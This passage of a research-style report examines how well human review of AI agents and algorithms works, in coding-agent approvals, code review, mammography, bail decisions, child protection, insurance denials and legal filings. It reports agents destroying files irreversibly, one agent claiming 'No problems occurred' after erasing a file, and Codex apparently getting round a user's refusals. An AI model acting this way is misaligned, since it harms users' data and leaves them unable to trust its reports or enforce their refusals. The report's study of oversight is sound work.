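These are shares of flagged sessions, and the shares of all sessions could be quite different. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which caused serious unrequested harm, and the safety systems flagged all 63. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if, for example, attempts that auto mode blocked also triggered flags. Anthropic doesn't say what triggers a flag or how many sessions it graded in each mode.

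Users also chose their own mode. Auto mode was still a preview in May and June, and the people who tried it may have had different projects, habits or levels of skill from those who didn't. The comparison could be biased in favour of either mode. Programmers may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse. Auto mode could look worse because it lets the agent work for longer, which gives more opportunities for something to go wrong.

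Anthropic's comparison of manual and auto mode may not compare a person's judgment with a model's. In manual mode, a rule that allows every Python command lets the agent run a harmful script without asking for approval, while auto mode sets such broad rules aside and checks the script. Some of the harm in the manually approved sessions could therefore come from actions that no person saw. The figures would still help someone choose between the two modes as people actually use them, but they don't measure how well people judge the approval requests they get.

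A model also did the grading, and it may miss the same kinds of harm as the model that checks actions in auto mode. A better test would randomly assign users to one of the two modes, then have people who don't know which mode was used grade a random sample of all sessions.

### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, an analysis first published in April 2026, collected 290 public reports of programming agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. The title refers to "YOLO mode", a nickname for letting an agent act without asking. Most reports came from GitHub, where programmers post problems with software, and others came from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of security flaws. The researchers left out cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

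The reports include 158 incidents with confirmed harm and 49 demonstrations of how an attacker could cause harm. The other 83 describe weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. Among the incidents and demonstrations where the outcome was clear, 40% involved irreversible damage, such as the loss of personal documents with no backup.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, so the user had no chance to refuse the harmful one. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information. Six reports involved both problems. Because review was missing in most of the 105, they provide little evidence of how well people review.

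The analysis shows how even a small change can be hard to spot in an approval prompt. A user asks Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to replace one word in a file outside the project folder. The approval prompt shows a line of code that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement, and then searches for both words. The user has to find the part that changes the file, a command called "sed -i". One of the possible answers is "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". The same command can edit other files, so a user who picks that answer to save time gives up more control over later edits than the prompt suggests.

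A longer explanation of the command wouldn't always help. A programmer who approves "cargo build", a routine command that assembles a program, may be running code she hasn't read, as with "python3 setup.py". If one of the program's components is malicious, that code can read the key she uses to log in to other computers. The agent may not detect this either, so its explanation may leave out the danger. In one report, an agent announced "No problems occurred" just after it had erased a file.

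The researchers' remedy lets the user judge a command's effects instead of the command itself. They built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The user can see which files the agent added, changed or deleted, and can discard all the changes. In 8 of 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, so it was up to the user to spot them. The user can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so the system asks before the agent opens sensitive files.

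The 290 reports can't show how often agents cause damage or how often users prevent it. Users have little reason to report a dangerous command they refused, and they can't report harm they never noticed, such as a stolen password. Among reports that said when the user became aware of the harm, 83% said somebody noticed at once, but this may be because people are more likely to report obvious damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label the whole set and reviewed its work. They could only go by what each report said, and users may not mention that they approved the action that caused the damage.

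### Code review when output doubles

Programmers can also check an agent's work after it has finished. This doesn't replace approving actions, because the finished code doesn't show which commands the agent ran or which files it read, as CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) points out. But many companies require a second person to review a change before it becomes part of the product, and they keep years of records of these reviews.

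*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) at one such company, a mid-sized business software firm, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. By April 2026, the company had attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

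| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by software | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. People still reviewed more than twice as many changes as before. But the share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed changes grew to roughly nine times its earlier level. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment about doubled.

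Despite this, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is also some evidence that the human reviews the company lost had not prevented many reverts, or that the automated reviewers prevented them instead.

It doesn't show that human review held up, because the table shows less review per change. Reverts are also a crude measure of quality, since a team that finds a fault may fix it with a new change instead of undoing the old one. By April 2026 developers were producing 2.6 times as many bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He and colleagues had no records linking fixes to faults, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old errors or new ones. But in the weeks after a developer's AI-written change went in, the developer was no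 more likely to submit a fix than a new feature to the same part of the code.

The share of reverts can understate the share of faulty changes because teams undo changes some time after making them. Suppose 20 of March's 1,000 changes, or 2%, are faulty. If the team undoes them in April, when it makes 1,300 changes, the reverts are only 1.5% of April's total. Other faults may not have surfaced by the time the study ended. People were also reviewing a smaller share of the changes, so more faults may have gone unnoticed. The records don't show how many of the silent approvals followed a careful reading.

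#### More comments and less review

Other records also show that people are reviewing a smaller share of AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Somebody other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes.

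*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied received more comments on average than pull requests written by people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

These findings are compatible because they measure different things. AI-written changes tend to be longer, so they can attract more comments per change but fewer per line. An average over reviewed changes also leaves out unreviewed ones, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that many AI-written changes get no review. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month. Individual reviewers may therefore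 be taking AI-written code seriously while the company as a whole checks less of its code.

### What developers say they check

Researchers have to ask people why they approve or refuse. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others. Of those surveyed, 107 answered questions about permissions and could choose more than one answer.

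| How people say they handle permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 76.6% |
| Look more carefully at unexpected requests | 63.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

If users do what they say, they read selectively, focusing on requests that look risky or out of place. This is a sensible way to handle a hundred prompts a day, but it depends on the risk being visible in the prompt. A request to run "cargo build" wouldn't look unusual to most programmers, even if the program contained a malicious component.

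In the interviews, one developer reads each request before deciding and finds it exhausting. Another stopped paying attention because the requests were so similar. A third had three hours to deliver some work and let the agent generate it without reading anything. When all three click "approve", a usage log records the same approval but not the reasons behind it. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn developers of automatic permission systems not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of what users want.

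A record of a refusal can be just as misleading. One developer who was interviewed turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the task. The developer thought Codex had found a way around the refusals and couldn't tell whether the new approach respected them. A log would show several refused actions, but Codex may have achieved the same result by other means. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. For example, a user could tell the agent not to open a password file, or not to try anything that requires the password.

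People may also describe stricter limits than their settings enforce. In the survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said the same about full administrative control of the computer. But a rule that allows any Python command may let the agent read every file its user can read, including sensitive ones. The survey and Anthropic's records cover different people, so they can't show how many users say they would never allow such access but have a rule that may permit it. A researcher could find out by asking people what they would never allow and, with their consent, checking their settings.

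Self-reports probably make review sound more thorough than it is. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study that found a gap between how code reviewers said they would review and how they actually did. Their own survey recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions. In the survey, 73% of respondents said they fully understood how their agents behave, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described their understanding as partial or absent.

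Respondents wanted more information as well as less work. More than half asked for a lasting record of what the agent had done, but 42.1% said they sometimes skip its reasoning or stop reading it early because they are short of time, tired or faced with too much text. A list of the files the agent opened and changed might suit them better than a longer transcript.

### Three months of reviewing a learning assistant

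Most of these developers supervise an agent while doing their own work, but some people review AI as an assigned duty. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Each week, every tutor had to read at least five conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and comment on the assistant's behavior. The tutors read the conversations afterwards, so they couldn't change an answer before a student saw it.

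The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and compared it to a chore. They couldn't see whether their comments had any effect, and one no longer wanted to read any more. A count of completed reviews would not have shown this, because a bored tutor can still submit five comments a week.

In the ninth week the researchers introduced a new interface that let tutors filter conversations, save some for later, share interesting ones with colleagues, write to students and receive feedback on their comments. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to revise the assistant's instructions, mainly so that it would explain less background and give away less in its hints.

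Tutors particularly liked the filter and the sharing page. All but one rated their sense of mastery higher than before, and the other gave the same rating. But they still doubted that their comments mattered, and they had the new interface for only about three weeks. Faas and colleagues didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so the study can't show whether happier tutors catch more of them.

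The filter could make review worse if reviewers relied on it alone. Tutors valued being able to pick the conversations they found most stimulating, but the assistant may make just as many mistakes in the dull ones. A university could let tutors choose three conversations a week and assign the other two at random, which would keep some variety in the work and give an estimate of the error rate.

Even with the new interface, the tutors were also unsure what they should look for. One tutor noticed a problem in one chat and the opposite problem in another, and several asked for common guidance so that their judgments would be fair. Faas and colleagues conclude that software can help reviewers see and discuss where they disagree, but someone in charge of the course has to decide how the assistant should behave.

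## Review in clinics, courts and public services

In some clinics, courts and public services, researchers can learn from later events whether a reviewer's decision was right. They rarely can when they watch programmers approve commands or tutors comment on a chatbot. A cancer that a radiologist overlooked may come to light within two years, and a defendant whom a judge released may fail to turn up in court. Researchers still have to choose which events to count, and they often can't see what would have happened if the reviewer had decided the other way.

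### One radiologist or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial used an AI risk score to assign mammograms with a low or intermediate score to one radiologist and those with a high score to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The AI also gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported mammography screening and 52,872 to standard double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the latest results, which cover interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed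 before the next round or within two years of the last one.

The table combines figures from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), the medical reference service epocrates, and an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The last two rows come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises.

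| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled for more tests (interim) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer (interim) | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The AI-supported group had 12% fewer interval cancers. That difference could be due to chance, but the researchers set out to show only that AI support was not worse by more than a small margin, and they did.

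The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so it rises whenever screening finds more, even if some of the extra tumours would never have harmed anyone. The AI-supported group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards. If interval cancers hadn't fallen, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* also reports fewer such cancers in the two years after AI-supported screening, but it will take longer to learn whether fewer women die.

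MASAI is a successful case of exception routing, but it was more cautious than the invoice example, in which nobody checked the entries the agent was confident about. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the score determined only whether a second did too. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, reports a 44.2% reduction in reading workload. Dropping every second reading would save 50%, so roughly 12% of mammograms must still have had two readers.

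The routing worked because the score was good enough at picking out mammograms where a second opinion might matter. The trial also followed women whose mammograms only one radiologist had read. A radiologist reading alone could infer that the AI hadn't rated the mammogram high-risk. If this had made radiologists careless, interval cancers would probably have increased.

Another screening programme can't assume it would get the same results from the same software. In the meta-analysis, recalls fell by 20% in a Danish programme that introduced AI but rose by 13% in a Spanish one. The meta-analysis attributes such differences to where a programme sets the threshold and how it settles disagreements, rather than to the algorithm. In a Danish simulation, AI reduced the reading workload by 62.6%. When two people normally read each mammogram, a saving above 50% would mean that some mammograms had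 no human reader, which MASAI did not test.

MASAI also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught. It can't separate the effect of routing from that of the decision support either. Another Swedish study kept the human and AI judgments separate by hiding the AI's results from the radiologists. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, one radiologist plus the AI detected 261 cancers, while two radiologists detected 250.

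### Judges who override a risk score

If a bail judge releases a defendant who then misses a court date, the court has a record of the mistake. But nobody finds out if she detains someone who would have come to court and stayed out of trouble.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for the 16% of cases with the highest arrest score and release for the rest. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

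A judge might override the algorithm simply because she is more lenient than the people who designed it. To separate leniency from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who releases 85% of defendants, the benchmark is what would happen if the court instead released the 85% with the lowest scores. The effect of her overrides is then

ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

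where M is the share of released defendants who miss court or face a new arrest before their case ends. If ΔM is above zero, her overrides made things worse by this measure.

The records give M for the judge but not for the algorithm, because she detained some of the low scorers it would have released. The researchers used other judges' decisions to estimate the algorithm's M. The court assigns cases almost at random among judges who work similar shifts, so they see similar defendants, and some of them release nearly all the low scorers. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for low scorers against the share of those released who later committed misconduct. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate what M would have been if the court had released every low scorer. They repeated this at different score cut-offs to get a benchmark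 for every judge.

The estimate was 13.8% for defendants the algorithm would release and 14.7% for all defendants. A judge who chose at random whom to release would also average 14.7%.

By this method, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than random choice. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges in other studies also often override recommendations.

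The comparison with random choice is less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. If 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct when released, the figure for those the judges detained is only about 9%. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, and changing it by that much would lower the 9% to 3% or raise it to 15%. The comparison with the algorithm changed little when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

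#### What marked out the better judges

The researchers couldn't reliably identify the individual judges in the top 10%, so they called a judge high-skill if the estimated chance that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. The group may therefore include some judges who did slightly worse than the algorithm. High-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and the defendants in those cases had similar scores and criminal records. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no clear difference to whether a judge was in the high-skill group, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in it.

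High-skill and low-skill judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. The judges received a report on each defendant with details such as an address, a phone number and a description of the charge. In about a tenth of cases, a pretrial officer had added a warning, for example that the defendant was a threat to a witness. Low-skill judges were harsher than high-skill judges on people with no phone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more lenient than high-skill judges towards defendants with a warning, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, and less on race.

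Low-skill judges were also influenced more by earlier, unrelated cases. After hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, such as murder or rape, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer of the other defendants who came before them over their next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rates barely changed. The researchers consider this evidence about why judges differ suggestive because they sorted the judges by results and then looked for differences.

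Judges may also follow an algorithm for reasons that have little to do with the defendant. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions made with and without recommendations and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who follows one may, for example, find it easier to defend herself if the defendant commits a crime.

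The law lets the city's judges consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is reasonable to assess them on that. But new arrests depend partly on where the police patrol, and M leaves out the job or home that a detained person may lose. The study also compares judges who had the algorithm with the algorithm alone, so it can't show whether the judges would have done better or worse without it.

### A fault in child-protection scores

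In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether a report of suspected child abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on records of the family's contact with welfare services, the courts and other agencies. If a child's score for the risk of removal from home reached 18, investigation was the default, and closing the case required a supervisor's approval.

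Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a fault had put wrong inputs into some scores, often zeros where records existed. Most scores were still correct or nearly so. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with what screeners did, using cases up to December 2017.

Screeners sent 66% of the cases marked for default investigation to an investigator. They were less likely to do so when the mark appeared only because the fault had corrupted the score, but they still sent 57% of these false alarms.

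Screeners compensated better for scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. After investigation, the agency opened a case for more than half of the underscored families, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

The screeners could do this without realising that a score was wrong. They had heard the caller's account and could open the correct records, so they could decide to investigate because of a worrying history, whatever the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was a key factor, and point out that the screeners had learned the job before the tool existed. A screener who ignored the tool completely could have produced much the same pattern, but the screeners as a group did not ignore it. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases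 that deserved the highest-risk mark, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

The study can't show how many children the screeners protected, because even the "correct" score only predicts whether a child will later enter foster care or the agency will receive another report. A reviewer who departs from such a prediction may be right, as with the health software that predicted cost.

### Later evidence from Allegheny and Colorado

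*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a follow-up on the same fault, found that senior screeners consistently sent more cases for investigation than their colleagues did. A family's chance of being investigated may therefore have depended partly on which screener took the call.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, examined 79,725 Allegheny County referrals, mainly for neglect, from 2010 to 2019. They counted a miss when a screener closed a case and a child in that case entered foster care within six months. After the county introduced the tool, misses fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of referrals for White children and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also became less common. Before the tool, screeners were 6.4 percentage points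 more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than a similar one with the same score involving a White child, a gap the tool roughly halved.

Misses decreased mainly among the highest-risk cases, where the tool made investigation the default. Children in these cases seem to have benefited because the default was harder to override, but during the fault, children benefited because staff could still override the tool. Requiring a supervisor's approval is a compromise that makes overrides harder but still possible, and how well it works depends on how often the score is wrong.

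This is a before-and-after comparison, and the researchers had no control group for misses. A court must order each removal, but it does so during or after the agency's investigation, so the measure is not independent of the service they were evaluating. Two of the three researchers also built the tool for the county and disclose interests in a data analytics company. The news agency AP quotes Logan Stapleton, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the county's claims about accuracy and racial disparity misleading. AP also reports that families aren't allowed to know their scores, so a parent can't point out a mistake in one.

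A randomized trial covering 4,681 children in Colorado gives stronger evidence. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) made a similar score available for some families and not others. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and could use the score or ignore it. When the score was available, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. That difference could be chance (p = 0.07), but an index of six types of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also lower (p = 0.046).

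Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%, which suggests that the teams were making better choices about which families to investigate. The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of those with high scores. The score summarised a family's history and couldn't take account of the new allegation. With the history already summarised, the teams seem to have paid more attention to what had changed. Their notes more often included words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", and the improvement was concentrated in complicated cases.

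Hospital records are a better test than removals because they come from outside the child-protection system, though they miss abuse that never leads to a hospital visit. The trial shows that the score helped the teams. It couldn't directly test whether the teams did better than the algorithm alone, because letting the algorithm decide was not legally or practically possible. Grimon and Mills instead used modelling to estimate that the teams did better.

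### Information, feedback and time

| Reviewers | Information beyond the score | Feedback on results | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish radiologists | Their own reading of the mammogram | Further tests on women they recall | 44% less reading overall |
| Bail judges | Address, details of the charge, officers' warnings | None on people they detain | Usually decide before a hearing of under five minutes |
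| Allegheny screeners | The caller's account and the original records | None, except after rare deaths or near-deaths | May be too short to read all the records closely |

A reviewer's overrides are useful only if the reviewer has relevant information that the algorithm lacks and gives it the right weight. All the judges had information that the algorithm lacked, but most did worse than the algorithm. What a caller has just seen happen to a child is plainly relevant to the decision to investigate. An out-of-state address turned out to be a poor guide to whether someone will return to court, although it seems relevant, and a judge has little chance of learning this from her own cases.

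The feedback that judges and screeners do get is also skewed toward bad outcomes. A judge may hear about a murder by someone on pretrial release, usually someone a different judge released, but not about the hundreds of people who came to court as promised. Allegheny's screeners learn what happened after they closed a case only if a child dies or nearly dies. Such feedback could make reviewers harsher without making them more accurate, and the low-skill judges' reaction to violent cases fits this.

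Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on the released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. None of these studies varied how much time reviewers had or tested whether feedback improves overrides. A court could test feedback by sending half of its judges, chosen at random, a monthly report on everyone they had released. The report should include defendants who committed no misconduct, because otherwise a judge might conclude that a missing phone number is a warning sign even when most of the people without one came to court. The report still couldn't show how the people a judge detained would have behaved if released.

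## Documented cases and the legal test of real review

The bail judges and call screeners in those studies looked at each case, but in some documented failures the person responsible for a decision hadn't looked at the case at all, or had looked only at what the software displayed. These failures can show how a check that everyone assumed was happening came to be skipped. Whether anyone really reviewed a decision also matters legally, because some laws apply only if nobody did, and others require that a person be able to review it.

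### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per claim

Many US states require a health insurer to have one of its doctors review a claim before refusing it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, that they expect this doctor to examine the patient's records and the coverage policy, and to use medical expertise. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

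Cigna adopted its PxDx system (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) more than a decade ago, well before today's AI. The software checks each test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the software marks the claim for refusal. Former employees said that doctors signed these refusals in batches without seeing any patient records, and one said it took ten seconds to submit 50. The doctors were a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, since each refusal needed a signature.

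One of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, is a doctor. His own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay for the test, calling it "not medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor's letter did refer to the records, so opening a file isn't enough if the reviewer then applies a bad standard.

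Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews take place after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from receiving care. The company did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

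Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, defended it differently. He agreed that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims, but said the list only identified those that Cigna had a right to refuse, and that reviewing each one by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors. His argument would be stronger if the list were always right. A doctor's review is meant to catch patients whose circumstances the list doesn't cover, which the doctor can't do without seeing their records.

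The company also had a financial reason to use the list. In 2014 it was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. It estimated that adding the test to PxDx would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, and it then added the test. In another document it estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal.

#### What time per decision can show

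The time a reviewer spends limits how much she can have read. Nobody can open a patient's file, read it and compare it with a policy in 1.2 seconds, so that average is strong evidence that Cigna's doctors left nearly all of the files unread. They may have read a few. At that rate, a batch of 50 claims takes a minute, and a doctor could have spent the whole minute on one claim and signed the other 49 unread.

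Monthly totals can show that reviews are too quick even if no software times each one. According to Cigna's scorecards, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if she had spent eight hours every weekday on nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

A longer time is weaker evidence of real review, because a reviewer can leave a file open while she does something else. If a company required 30 seconds per claim, some reviewers would just wait. A short time can also be reasonable for a simple check. The invoice clerk needs only a few seconds to see that two invoices have the same number. To interpret its logs, a company could time several careful people on a sample of the same work and look for decisions made much faster than theirs.

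#### The litigation

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the surviving claims included breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in the interests of plan members. The judge relied on Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to use of automated algorithm in benefit decisions allowed to proceed* explains that the claims for unpaid benefits ran into difficulty because the plaintiffs had not identified specific plan terms that entitled them to payment.

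The judge also accepted that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had refused their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. This is a common obstacle. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that insurers sometimes deny that an algorithm handled a claim, and that plaintiffs can struggle to prove that one did. Patients can't tell from a doctor's signature on a letter whether the doctor read anything.

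The case is still going, despite an order of dismissal dated 13 August 2026 that is listed in Georgetown Law's *Kisting-Leung et al v. Cigna Corporation et al*. Eleven days after that order, two plaintiffs and Cigna asked the court for a new timetable in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The plaintiffs proposed a deadline of 29 October for requesting permission to represent other patients as a class, and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

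### Court filings with invented citations

A lawyer who signs a court filing takes responsibility for the cases it cites. If an AI tool drafted the filing, she sees fluent paragraphs whose case names, dates and quotations look like any others. She is meant to confirm that each case exists, contains the quoted words and supports the argument. Her time for checking depends on the court's deadline and when she receives the draft.

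Damien Charlotin, a French researcher, keeps a database of court decisions about filings that relied on material invented by AI. It contained 2,334 cases when Robert interviewed him for the ABA Journal on 23 November (*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Charlotin tracks only false citations that a court discussed in more than a passing reference.

That month the European Court of Human Rights, in *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026), announced one of the more severe sanctions. The lawyer had used AI to draft her written arguments in a case before the court. The court found three kinds of error:

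- cases that did not exist
- invented paragraphs in real judgments
- real judgments that were irrelevant to her argument or contradicted it

She could have detected the first kind by searching the court's online database for the case name. For the second she would have had to open the judgment, and for the third, to read and understand it. She called the mistakes "inaccuracies" and admitted that she had not checked all the citations sufficiently. The court called that an understatement, because she had not checked some of them at all and a cursory search would have exposed many of the errors.

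Most sanctions are milder. Vaquill, which sells legal data, analysed the American entries in Charlotin's database in October 2026 and counted 587 involving lawyers, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction (Vaquill, 2026). In the 158 entries with an amount above one dollar, the median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000, though these figures include legal fees as well as fines. Courts also punish what lawyers do after someone spots the error. In one case, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

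The consequences for clients can be more serious than the fines. In a murder appeal, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer who had submitted police testimony invented by ChatGPT, as The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports.

Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes three lawyers who broke professional conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities. A Delaware judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but spared the third, the local lawyer. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, which left him almost no time to review it, but he took responsibility for its errors.

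Many of the people in these cases are not lawyers. In Vaquill's count, 885 of the 1,492 American entries involved people representing themselves. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally puts the share at 64% in a British collection that includes suspected and disputed cases. Someone without legal training may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, or where to check that a case is real.

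People who follow the problem closely disagree about its scale. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. He recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he largely attributes the fall to better AI models and tools. Lee, a barrister, had expected better technology to solve the problem by now and says he was wrong. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found invented content at rates of 17% to 33% in specialised legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering, though newer versions may do better.

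The quarterly figures may also exaggerate the fall. Vaquill found 2,184 cases in the database in mid-October, and Robert's total six weeks later was 150 higher. But Robert gives only 117 cases for the fourth quarter so far, so at least 33 of the added cases seem to be from earlier quarters. The third-quarter figure could rise further as Charlotin finds more decisions.

In these failures, the reviewers had a reliable reference standard and didn't use it. A lawyer can check whether a case exists in under a minute, whereas checking the long police analyses that Relins and Birks describe can take as long as doing the work.

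### The strike on a school in Minab

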